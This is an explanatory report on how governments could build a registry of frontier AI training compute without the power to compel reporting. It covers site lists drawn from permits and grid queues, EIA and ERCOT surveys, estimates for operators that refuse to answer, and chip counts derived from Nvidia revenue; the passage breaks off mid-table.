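# Building a registry of frontier AI training compute when regulators cannot compel reporting

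## What a compute registry records and why governments lack one

A compute registry is a government's record of where large numbers of AI chips are, who controls them, and which large AI models developers train on them. "Compute" means the amount of calculation done, or the capacity to do it. Legislators have already written rules that depend on how much compute went into a model, but officials have little to check developers' figures against. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the arrangements of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. All three relied on what developers reported about themselves, and none had an independent technical means of verifying it. A registry would supply some of the missing evidence, but an official building one today has to rely mostly on volunteered answers, sales records and outside observation.

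### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Developers connect thousands of these chips into a cluster so they can work on one job. The largest jobs are often training runs, which produce a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data.

FLOP measures the size of a training run in total arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or cluster in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

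An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Other chips are faster or slower, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. A thousand chips that each reach 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the same format count as 2,500 H100-equivalents. A newer chip may have circuits for very short numbers that the H100 lacks, so comparing the two in that format overstates the newer chip's advantage.

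These units can be used to convert a chip count into a training time. A cluster of 30,000 H100s has a peak of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Chips spend part of every run waiting for data and for one another, so this example assumes that the run achieves 40% of the peak (its utilization), or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. That size is a useful benchmark because a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked on taking office, required developers to report runs above it.

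### Three lists that do not match

Proposals for a registry differ in what they would list. Some would list chips. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international non-profit body, would give each AI chip an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, and would log every sale, rental and scrapping, with sales and rentals entered within about a week. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) starts earlier in the supply chain, with chipmakers reporting the number, specifications and buyers of the chips they produce. Energy agencies list sites instead. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a scheme for listing training runs, in which developers notify a government before they train a highly capable model and compute providers confirm the notice before granting access.

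None of these lists can substitute for the others. Suppose a property company runs a data center in Ohio. A cloud company leases space there and installs 50,000 H100s of its own, and a developer in California rents 30,000 of them for a year, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and most of a fourth, or for hundreds of small ones. The list of sites has one entry, under the property company's name. The chip register has 50,000 entries under the cloud company's name, and the list of runs has three or more under the developer's. If the developer splits a run between this cluster and another in Texas, that run belongs to two sites. Only the leases and rental contracts connect the three lists, and those are private.

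*OHGOOD* gives two real examples of such arrangements. OpenAI rented its compute from Microsoft, and Anthropic rented from Google and Amazon. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that tenants had rented space in local data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). An inspector with only a list of buildings would not have noticed the chips leave. Users can also be in a different country from the chips they use. A US rule of November 2026 requires a license to export chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than a set capacity. That capacity is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

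### What one entry should contain

The site is the most practical unit for an entry because buildings don't move. Each entry has separate fields for the companies and the training runs. The table shows such an entry for the Ohio example.

| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Address or coordinates, and which buildings count as one site | Two buildings on one campus, central Ohio |
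| Operator | Company that runs the building | The property company |
| Owner | Company to which the chips belong | The cloud company |
| User | Company whose work runs on the chips, and its share | The developer, 30,000 chips; the rest unknown |
| Chips | Types and counts, with H100-equivalents | 50,000 H100s |
| IT power | Electricity available to computing equipment, without cooling and other building loads | 70 MW |
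| Network | Which chips can work on one job, and how fast the links are | Clusters of 30,000 and 20,000; link speed unknown |
| Runs | Each known run above a set size, with its dates | One of about 10²⁶ FLOP, spring 2026 |
| Source | Origin of each value | Chips: seller's records. Power: utility. Run: developer's announcement |
| Date | When each value was last known to hold | Chips: June 2026. Power: January 2026 |
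| Uncertainty | A range for each number | 45,000–55,000 chips; run of 0.5–2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Several of these fields need a rule before anyone can fill them in. A registry could borrow its definition of a site's boundary from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) defines a data center facility as a dedicated building, or a marked-off part of one, that mainly houses servers, together with its power, cooling and network systems. EIA's newest survey proposal also covers campuses where several buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

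The network field shows whether chips are connected as a cluster or only housed in the same building. The 2023 executive order set its threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 16-bit speeds that is about 100,000 H100s, so the Ohio site would have fallen below the threshold, even though 30,000 of its chips could complete a reportable training run in just over three months. A registry that used the cluster threshold but not the one for training runs would have missed the site.

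An entry that combines a utility filing with a press report is of little use unless it records their sources, dates and uncertainty. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) examines governments' lists of their own AI systems and finds that what these lists show depends on which systems are included, what the fields can express and whether anyone fills them in. A compute registry must therefore record "no large runs" and "nobody has asked" as different entries, because a blank field could mean either.

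### A registry of models is something else

A model registry is different from a compute registry. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a central database of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. Developers would register a model before deploying it to the public and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would give the model's parameter count, its training compute, the amount and origin of its training data, its general design, the hardware, the security measures and any test results. A developer that failed to register would be fined a percentage of its turnover, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they use is registered.

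The two registries share one or two fields, chiefly training compute, but they collect information at different times. A model registry of this design first records a model when the developer is about to release it, so a company need not register a model it trains and keeps for its own use. A compute registry can show the cluster before the training run begins, but it doesn't record what the resulting model can do. McKernon and colleagues' registry can also be enforced through customers, who can refuse an unregistered model, while a record of chips lacks this means of enforcement. The idea of a model registry remains current in Washington. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by King & Spalding, describes a bill that would have the standards agency NIST set up a public registry of frontier models.

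### What governments want the record for

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) uses "visibility" to mean knowledge of who develops and uses compute-intensive AI, and how. Officials want that knowledge for several purposes, some of which require much more accuracy than others.

A registry can give early warning of large runs even if its numbers are rough. If the chip count in the worked example is wrong by a factor of two, the run takes 48 or 193 days instead of 96, and a ministry still learns that somebody could finish a run of that size within the year. For this purpose, entries must be up to date and the list must include the biggest clusters, but small clusters hardly matter.

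Enforcing a legal threshold requires more precise estimates, but only for runs near the threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a regulator's estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, it can be confident that a run it estimates at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is over and that one at 3 × 10²⁵ is under. For a run it estimates at 10²⁶, it will need the developer's own logs. The regulator also has to identify the right company, and if its record lists only the building's owner, it will contact the landlord instead of the developer.

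Grid planners need to know where computing facilities are and how much power they draw, but have little use for the names of the users. Their current figures are imprecise. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects, by modelling planned equipment shipments, that data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. A registry could narrow that range without being especially exact. But an accurate national total would not help a utility size a substation, so for grid planning, errors at individual sites matter more than errors in the total.

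Checking compliance with an international agreement is the most demanding use of a registry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that everyone with a cluster above a threshold declare it to the national authorities, who would compare the declarations with records of where chips went. Missing entries matter most for this use. If the world held ten million H100-equivalents (a round number for illustration), a registry with 95% coverage would leave 500,000 unaccounted for, enough for sixteen clusters of 30,000. That coverage would be excellent for grid planning but would do little to reassure a government that feared a secret project. False descriptions of how compute was used are also a problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion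 of compute on weather simulations.

### Why track compute, and what it misses

Chips are physical objects, unlike a model's other main ingredients, data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost. Heim and colleagues argue that training an advanced system takes thousands of specialized chips, usually in data centers that draw a great deal of power, so a developer can hardly do it unnoticed. Chips can also be counted, their speeds are known, and few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board attributes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Pistillo and colleagues add that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but not the finished model's abilities, and that universities and small firms stay out of scope because they can't afford large runs.

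The objection is that compute is an imperfect sign of what a model can do, and a worse one of the harm it might cause. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Heim and colleagues put that at about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Models can be improved after training too, and Pistillo and colleagues cite gains equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute.

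They reply that compute should serve as a filter. A large figure is a reason to examine the model itself through tests and questions, and the law should let regulators adjust the threshold as the technology changes. Heim and colleagues add that as long as more compute keeps yielding better models, the most capable ones will probably come from the few developers with the most compute. This answers the objection for large general-purpose models but not for specialized ones, so a government worried about small biological models needs another instrument. This gap matters less for a registry than for a legal threshold, because a registry entry imposes no duty and only gives officials a company to approach.

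Decentralized training is a more serious problem for a registry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at spreading one run over many smaller clusters. If that becomes normal at the frontier, looking for large sites will no longer be the way to find frontier runs, and a registry organized by large sites will lose much of its value.

### No list, and no general power to ask

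A government that wants to track compute still has to find the sites. EIA ran into this problem when it piloted a survey on 50 data center buildings. According to EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021), publishable statistics would require the industry's cooperation and a high-quality frame, which is the list from which a survey picks whom to contact. EIA knew of no comprehensive list of data centers.

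Private lists have not made up for the lack of a government registry. A Harvard-led team estimating the electricity use of the largest US data centers started with 675 candidate sites from a commercial vendor and could confirm 403 of them from satellite images and building maps, as Tom's Hardware reported in *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers between 10% and 20% of the AI clusters that meet its definition, including about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. It contains about half of the systems that carried out the 25 largest known training runs, so a government that relied on it for early warning would have missed the other half.

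Even a perfect list of companies that house AI chips would only tell officials whom to ask, because no general US law requires those companies to say whose chips they house or what runs on them. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring reports on frontier models and computing clusters, as Shepardson reported in *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*, but the proposal lapsed. The Energy Information Administration's 2026 pilot surveys are voluntary.

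In Texas, data center developers' willingness to disclose information depended heavily on the terms of the request. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, audited data centers' energy and water use on the governor's instructions and promised to keep individual answers confidential; 95% of the projects responded. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and by 3 December 2026 six had indicated that they were open to it, as KEDT reported in *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Because the audit combined an official instruction with a promise of confidentiality, it is unclear which contributed more to the 95% response rate. Still, for a registry that depends on goodwill, the Texas figures favor keeping entries confidential, as McKernon and colleagues want, over making them fully public by default, as *OHGOOD*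 would for its chip register.

EIA is now trying to move beyond voluntary responses. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it told Senator Warren in April that it planned a mandatory national survey, and on 27 November it proposed an annual one for data centers of 1 MW or more. The survey would have about 1,400 filers, and the comment period runs to 26 January 2027. It could supply much of a registry's list of sites, but it covers energy, so the registry would still need another source for training runs.

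## Listing the sites and asking their operators

If no list of data centers exists, officials can build one from records that companies file for other reasons. They then have to work out which records describe the same building and which companies own or operate it. Most of this work is clerical, but an operator missing from the list never receives a questionnaire, and careful handling of the other operators' answers can't correct that omission.

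### Gathering the names

A company that builds a large data center leaves a record when it acquires land, arranges its electricity supply, gets local permission and, often, asks for tax relief.

| Record | What it usually gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection requests | Location, megawatts wanted, target date | Many projects never go ahead |
| Building and zoning permits | Exact parcel of land, floor area, contractor | Thousands of local offices hold them |
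| Air permits for generators | Number and size of backup or on-site generators | Generator capacity can exceed what the computers use |
| Tax-incentive agreements | Promised investment and jobs, sometimes the parent company | Developers may use a code name until late |
| Public procurement records | Government and university clusters, often with chip types | Nothing on private purchases |
| Company announcements and investor statements | Customers, opening dates, sometimes chip counts | Companies choose what to announce |
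| Commercial directories | Many sites in one format | Stale and duplicate entries |

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, appears in several of these records. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle told its investors on 10 September that it had six of the campus's eight buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, converts that to 618 MW and estimates that the last two buildings came online around 1 November, which Oracle hasn't confirmed. The city granted the project a tax abatement, so there is a local file on it too. An official with these records would know where the campus is, roughly how much power it has and when it opened, but not how many chips it holds.

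Grid records alone would miss sites that generate their own electricity ("behind-the-meter" power). The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of at least 46 such data centers with a combined 56 GW. That is more than half of the record peak demand on the Texas grid, so much of this capacity almost certainly has not been built yet. Air permits are the better source for these sites, because a gas plant needs one whether or not it connects to the grid.

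Existing energy statistics don't make the sites easier to list. Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest* points out that surveys of utilities' sales generally sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. Data centers are therefore counted in the same category as offices and shops.

### Turning records into sites

Suppose an official looking for the Ohio campus described earlier finds three records. A utility has a request for 90 MW from Maple Run Holdings LLC. The county has a tax agreement for "Project Falcon", which has two buildings. A commercial directory lists "Columbus 4" at 70 MW. If the official counts each record as a separate site, the registry gains three sites and at least 160 MW.

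To merge the three records, the official first converts each address to a parcel number, the identifier that a land registry gives a plot. Records on the same or adjoining parcels are candidates for a match, and the official then compares their power, floor area and dates. Here all three are on one parcel. The two power figures are compatible because the utility's 90 MW includes cooling and other building loads, while the directory's 70 MW covers only the computers. The official therefore lists one site with 70 MW of IT power and keeps the three original records attached to the entry, so someone can undo the merger if it proves wrong.

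When matching records, officials may mistake two sites for one in places such as Northern Virginia, where competitors' buildings stand next to each other. They may also fail to recognize that two records describe the same building and count it twice. Missing a site does more harm than counting one twice if the aim is early warning of large training runs, so doubtful pairs should stay separate, with a note that they may be duplicates. The registry can give national totals with and without these possible duplicates.

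Maple Run Holdings is a shell company created for one project. Developers use shells to limit their liability and to keep landowners from learning who the buyer is and raising the price. The state's company register gives a mailing address and a registered agent, but one agent may act for thousands of companies, so a shared agent is weak evidence that two companies are related. Signatures are better evidence. If an executive of a known data center company signed the county tax agreement, that company is probably the parent, and the official can check whether its annual report lists the shell as a subsidiary. If the official cannot identify the parent, the entry should show it as unknown and the questionnaire should go to the shell's address.

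Even when the parent company is correctly identified, it is usually only the site's operator. An operator that rents out space knows how much power each tenant draws but may not know which chips the tenant has installed. The official therefore has to ask the operator for the site's power and its tenants, ask the tenants which chips they own, and ask the chips' owners who uses them. Only the owners' answers should count toward the chip total. Otherwise the Ohio site's 50,000 H100s could enter the registry three times, once from each company. Some operators' contracts will forbid them to name a tenant, so the entry will give the power figure but leave the owner and user blank.

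Entries that nobody can confirm should stay on the frame until someone shows that the sites are not there, because writing to a data center that doesn't exist takes little time or money. Strict confirmation makes more sense for a published estimate than for a mailing list. The Harvard-led team kept only the sites it could verify, and Grist notes that its electricity estimates are therefore likely undercounts. The 142 Virginia sites on the team's list account for about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller, put data centers' share of its own Virginia sales at 28%. The gap doesn't measure how many sites the team missed, because the two percentages have different denominators and the team left out smaller data centers on purpose.

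### Why the Texas queue overstates what companies will build

Grid connection requests are the most attractive source for a frame because they come with a location and a size, but they are also the easiest to misread because many of the projects may never be built. By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects had asked to connect to ERCOT's grid in Texas, about 90% of them data centers, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Together they requested more than 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

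A place in the queue can be worth a great deal to a developer, and applying costs little by comparison. Some developers apply before they have a customer. Others apply in several places for a single project. A company that wants one 500 MW campus and files requests in four counties adds 2,000 MW to the queue. To discourage this, Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, according to Kern. A duplicate in another state can still go unnoticed, so a national registry would have to compare requests across states. Other states are working on special electricity rates for large users and other measures against speculative projects, according to *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026).

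ERCOT began sorting the requests in September for its first group study of large power users, known as Batch Zero.

| ERCOT's provisional category | Projects | Total | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load, the top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW |
| Studied load, the second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW | 809 MW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW |

The averages are calculated from the National Law Review's totals. The three groups add up to 496.5 GW, so they can't be a breakdown of the 474 GW queue in August. But ERCOT excluded 61% of the capacity in these groups, and the average excluded project is two and a half times the size of the average top-tier project. A registry that ranked sites by requested power would therefore put many of the least advanced projects at the top.

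Neither exclusion from one study nor a place in the top tier settles whether a project will be built. The top tier alone totals 66.4 GW, almost three-quarters of the grid's record demand. Politics can also change the outlook within days. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center projects on 3 August, and ERCOT paused its study and its approvals for large data centers to draw power. EIA then cut its forecast of growth in Texas electricity demand in 2027 from 14% to 6%, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido de consumo* (2026). As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT's pause had ended, and governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium.

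A registry can still use the queue if it records each project's status (requested, site secured, under construction, connected or chips installed) and the date it last changed. Only connected sites should count as existing capacity. The US Department of Energy wants similar tracking for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a filing in which the department asked for a way to track continuously whether each project enters service or the developer delays, shrinks or cancels it. The department wants to charge the right customers for new power plants, but a registry could use the same information to decide which entries to remove. 商傳媒 reported that federal regulators have also approved a proposal to have utilities report users of 50 MW or more to a large-load list, which would help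 with sites that already draw power.

### EIA's pilot surveys

Once an agency has a list of sites, it can start questioning their operators. EIA withdrew a compulsory 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners after a lawsuit and agreed to destroy the data, Utility Dive reported. In March 2026 it tried again in stages, starting with a small pilot that its administrator, Tristan Abbey, called "a data exploration exercise" in Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

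EIA (2026) announced three pilots on 25 March. It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA had identified 196 companies that operated data centers in these places, and it planned to ask each about at least one site there. In its letter to Senator Warren two weeks later, EIA listed the topics:

- annual electricity use and on-site generation
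- the type of data center, its floor area and its year of construction
- cooling systems
- "server metrics" and power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the part that its computing equipment uses

No respondent got every question. EIA picked a subset for each location to limit the work involved.

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office before they survey the public. EIA chose to use a standing approval for testing questionnaires, so responses were voluntary and the results won't be official statistics, although EIA may use them in research reports. The agency asked for responses by May and planned to follow with a second round, using a revised questionnaire, in at least three more states. It expected to finish both rounds by 30 September.

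Voltgrid News found no published results from EIA's pilots as of 28 November, so there is no response rate to show how many companies will answer such questions voluntarily. Even a high response rate would not support a national total, let alone a list of the largest clusters, because a company with forty buildings could answer for one and count as a full respondent. If it chose the building itself, it might pick one with nothing sensitive inside. The design is acceptable for finding out whether people understand a question.

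### The proposed annual survey, Form EIA-872

The 1 MW threshold in EIA's proposed annual survey refers to IT design capacity, the power a site's computing equipment is designed to use. The Ohio campus has 70 MW for 50,000 H100s, or 1.4 kW per chip including its share of the servers and network. At that rate, 1 MW supports about 700 H100s, which would take 11 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is therefore far lower than a registry of frontier training needs, and the registry could use 10 MW instead without missing a large cluster.

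EIA's figure of 1,400 filers is harder to interpret. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* cites general estimates of about 5,000 US data centers. EIA may expect most of those to fall below 1 MW, or some companies to cover several buildings in one filing. Anyone building a registry would need to know which explanation is right, since a combined filing may not show how much power each building has.

EIA's April plan called for a mandatory survey, but the agency has not publicly confirmed whether companies will have to answer. A 1974 law already lets EIA demand data from major energy users, according to a letter published by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office. But Voltgrid News reports that the November notice doesn't specify whether the survey would be mandatory or list the questions. EIA says only that the survey will cover energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics".

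That wording does not commit EIA to ask about AI chips. The closest item in the pilots covered server metrics, which might not distinguish a rack of H100s from a rack of ordinary web servers. Adding a question about how many AI chips of each model were in the building on the last day of the year would help a registry more than the rest of the form. The form still needs the budget office's approval, and anyone, including another government agency, can propose such a question during the comment period.

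Even with that question added, delays and confidentiality would limit the survey's use. The first survey, in 2027, would collect data for the previous year, so a cluster that opened in February 2027 would not appear until the 2028 survey. By then, its owner could have finished several large training runs. EIA would also publish only combined figures, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. That law lets an agency use protected answers for statistics but not for regulation, so EIA could not pass a company's form to an official who wanted to know where a training run was taking place.

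A registry would therefore need its own list of sites, though it could use EIA's totals to check it. If the registry's entries for Virginia added up to 4 GW of IT power and EIA published 5 GW, officials would know that a fifth was missing, but not where to look.

### What electricity use reveals about AI chips

Suppose the Ohio operator reports that the campus used 552 GWh in a year, with a PUE of 1.2. Dividing 552 by 1.2 gives 460 GWh for the computing equipment, an average of 52.5 MW. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is enough to run 37,500 H100s at full power all year, or 50,000 at three-quarters of full power. A large number of ordinary servers could use the same amount with no AI chips on the site. Newer chips do more calculations per unit of electricity, so the same 52.5 MW could mean considerably more compute.

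An energy survey is much better at ruling sites out. A cluster of 30,000 H100s needs about 42 MW, so a site with 5 MW of IT power cannot contain one. If a registry had the design capacity of every site, it could exclude most of the country's data centers and concentrate on the few large enough to hold such a cluster.

Annual totals hide training runs in particular. The 96-day run from the earlier example would use about 97 GWh. Spread over a year, that averages only 11 MW, which looks like a small site running steadily. Monthly figures would show a jump to 42 MW for about three months, although a cloud company serving a busy customer might produce the same pattern.

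Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) proposes a more useful form. The advocacy group wants Congress to have EIA collect separate figures for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and to split AI work into training and inference (running a finished model for users). The split would show officials where training happens. But a building's operator often can't report it, because the same chips can do both jobs and only the company using them knows which they are doing. EIA would have to ask the companies that use the chips, and its pilots went to the companies that run the buildings.

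### Reporting under a legal duty

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive makes reporting compulsory for data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for about 350 H100s. Operators report every year on matters such as floor area, energy and water use, waste heat and renewable energy, and the data go into a European database. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, and the public sees combined figures for each country rather than individual answers. Like EIA's pilots, the scheme concerns energy, and operators don't have to report how many AI chips a site has or which models its users train.

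A legal duty to report also doesn't give regulators a list of the companies it covers. Suppose a ministry expects 1,000 sites to file, receives 600 reports, and announces a reporting rate of 60%. If the country has 1,500 sites above the threshold, the actual rate is 40%, and the ministry wouldn't know to contact the other 500. Anyone who quotes a reporting rate should therefore ask where the expected number came from. For AI compute, the rate should be calculated by megawatts as well as by sites, because one missing campus may matter more than a few hundred missing server rooms.

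In Texas, heavy official pressure got most companies to answer an agency that already knew whom to ask. ERCOT's audit covered 247 projects that had requested at least 75 MW and 214 that had requested between 25 and 75 MW, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). Developers had until 12 October to answer more than 250 questions, including some on ownership and controlling interests, and attest to the accuracy of their answers. Kern reports that 93% of companies had answered by 5 November; the later figure is 95%.

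The developers had a strong reason to comply. Governor Abbott had halted approvals for large new grid connections until the audit was complete, and ERCOT would tell him and the utility commission who hadn't answered. Developers had failed to respond to Texas's earlier surveys of data centers' water use, and Abbott eventually ordered the state's water board to penalize them. The 95% figure is therefore poor evidence of what a registry could achieve just by asking. It also covers projects that want a connection, many of which don't exist yet, whereas a registry needs answers from sites that are already running and have nothing to gain from the grid operator.

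About 23 of the 461 projects had still not answered. Because the response rate counts projects rather than capacity, it doesn't show how much power these projects requested. The total would be less than 0.6 GW if each requested 25 MW, but nearly 19 GW if they were as large as the average project that ERCOT excluded from Batch Zero.

### When the largest operators refuse

This problem is worse for AI compute than for most subjects of official surveys, because a few companies hold so much of it. In a hypothetical country with 100 operators and a million H100-equivalents, ten large operators share 80% of the capacity equally, so each has 80,000. The other ninety average about 2,200 each. Every operator gets the questionnaire and 98 reply, but the two that refuse are both large operators.

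The response rate is 98%, but the two operators that refused have 160,000 H100-equivalents between them, or 16% of the country's compute. Each could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days at the 40% utilization assumed earlier. If two of the small operators had refused instead, the response rate would have been the same, but less than half a percent of the compute would be missing.

A common way to fill the gap is to assume that the operators who refused resemble those who answered. The 98 respondents report 840,000 in total, an average of about 8,600 each. Giving each missing operator that average brings the estimate to about 857,000, which recovers only a tenth of what was missing and makes the result look more complete than it is. It works better to compare the two refusals with the eight large operators that answered. Those eight average 80,000, and using that figure for the two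 refusals gives exactly a million. The match is exact only because the example made the ten large operators equal. Real large operators differ in size several times over, and there are too few of them for an average to estimate any one of them well.

Large operators also seem more likely to refuse, because they have more commercial secrets to protect, more customers whose contracts forbid disclosure and probably more lawyers. A company hiding a project from its government has the strongest motive to refuse. If the registry is meant to give early warning, the operators that refuse may be the ones officials most wanted to hear from.

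### Getting more answers, and using the ones that never come

The first remedy is to contact every large operator but only a sample of the small ones, as survey statisticians often do. In the example, an agency would approach all ten large operators and perhaps thirty of the ninety small ones, then multiply the small ones' answers by three. This takes 40 questionnaires instead of 100. The agency should spend the staff time it saves on the large operators, because an answer from one more of them adds as much compute to the registry as answers from 36 small ones. It should find a named contact at each, phone before the form arrives, and visit if it gets no reply.

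The agency has to know roughly which operators are large before it asks, so its list of sites should include a provisional size for each one, taken from permits or utility records. The agency can also use these sizes to calculate a second response rate, weighted by capacity. If permits show that the two operators that refused have about 16% of the listed megawatts, the agency can report that 98% of operators answered, representing about 84% of known capacity, so that readers know a large amount of capacity is missing.

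Deciding how much confidentiality to promise is more difficult. The strongest protection an agency can offer is a promise to use the answers only for statistics. This may persuade companies to answer that would otherwise refuse, but the agency then couldn't use their answers in a registry that has to name the operator of each cluster. Because a few companies hold most of the compute, even a state total may reveal the figure for the one large company there. Statistical agencies generally withhold such totals.

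One compromise would be to split the questions between two agencies. A registry office could ask for each site's location, operator and IT power under ordinary business confidentiality, which would allow officials to contact the company about a training run. A statistical agency could collect the chip counts and publish only national totals. Officials would then know where the large sites are, but would have to use other evidence to estimate which chips each one holds.

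Operators may be willing to publish some facts and not others. When ERCOT asked Texas developers for permission to publish their answers, its first request included each site's GPS coordinates. KEDT reported that Chad Seely, a senior vice president at ERCOT, suggested that worries about exact locations partly explained why so few had agreed. ERCOT will now ask for the county instead, but developers must release all of the remaining answers or none, and the state won't publish a list of the projects that decline. A registry should probably let operators choose which fields to make public, since an entry that gives the county and power capacity but not the owner is still better than no entry.

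Short questionnaires help too, though the evidence for this is less clear than one might expect. ERCOT got its 95% with more than 250 questions, because developers needed its approval. An agency without that power has to keep the work down. EIA estimates a total of 12,200 hours for its 1,400 filers, which is nearly nine hours each. A voluntary compute survey could get by with five questions, most of which a site manager could answer in an hour:

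- Where is the site, and which company operates it?
- How much IT power can it use today?
- How many AI chips of each model are in it, and who owns them?
- What is the largest number of them that can work on one job?
- On what date were these answers correct?

Questions about customers and training runs are more sensitive and should be sent separately, so that a company that refuses to answer them will still return the basic form. A shorter form is also practical to send more often. EIA is also moving toward annual surveys in other sectors, and in May it proposed one on manufacturers' energy use (EIA, 2026). Even a year is a long gap for AI clusters, and a five-question form could go to the largest operators every quarter.

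Some operators will refuse to report, whatever the agency does. The registry should record each refusal with its date and publish a range for the listed operators' total compute instead of a single figure. The low end of the range is the compute that operators have reported plus, for each operator that refused, the smallest amount consistent with other evidence. The high end is the reported compute plus the largest such amount for each of those operators.

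In the example, *R* is 840,000. Suppose utility records show that neither of the two silent operators can draw more than 150 MW for its computing equipment, and there is no evidence that either has installed any chips. Then *L*ᵢ is zero and *U*ᵢ is about 107,000 H100s, so the total is between 840,000 and 1,054,000. If an official later learns that each site has been drawing at least 100 MW for AI chips, *L*ᵢ rises to about 71,000 and the range narrows to between 983,000 and 1,054,000. The agency doesn't have to guess how the silent operators compare with the others to calculate either range.

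The range depends on the conversion from power to chips, which assumes H100s. If the operators that did not reply have installed more efficient chips, the same 150 MW supports more H100-equivalents and the upper limit is too low. The range also covers only operators on the list, so it omits any site that appears in no permit, grid request or directory.

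## Estimating the stock of AI chips from sales

A survey cannot count chips at sites missing from its list. Sales figures can help because a few companies sell nearly all AI chips, and someone pays for every chip even if officials do not know where it is installed.

### From revenue to chips

Most chip makers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, but those listed on a stock exchange publish their revenue every quarter. To turn revenue into chips, an analyst starts with what a maker earned from data centers and removes networking equipment, software and cloud services. The analyst then splits the rest among the maker's chip models and divides each part by that model's average price:

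*chips of one model = hardware revenue × the model's share of it ÷ the model's average price*

Multiplying the number of chips sold of each model by that model's speed relative to an H100 gives its sales in H100-equivalents. Adding these up across chip models gives total sales for the quarter. Adding up the quarters and subtracting retired chips gives the stock.

Epoch AI uses this method for Nvidia, the largest seller. The example below applies it to the quarter that ended in July 2025, when Nvidia was moving from Hopper chips (H100 and H200) to the newer Blackwell chips (B200 and B300).

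| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center revenue | $41 billion | Nvidia's accounts |
| Networking | 18% of that | Assumption; Epoch's figure for recent years is 15–20% |
| Software and cloud services | 3% of the remainder | Assumption; Epoch allows 1–5% |
| Revenue shares | Hopper 20%, B200 40%, B300 40% | Assumption, guided by Nvidia's comments to investors |
| Average prices | $26,000, $37,000 and $43,000 | Assumption, near the middle of Epoch's ranges |
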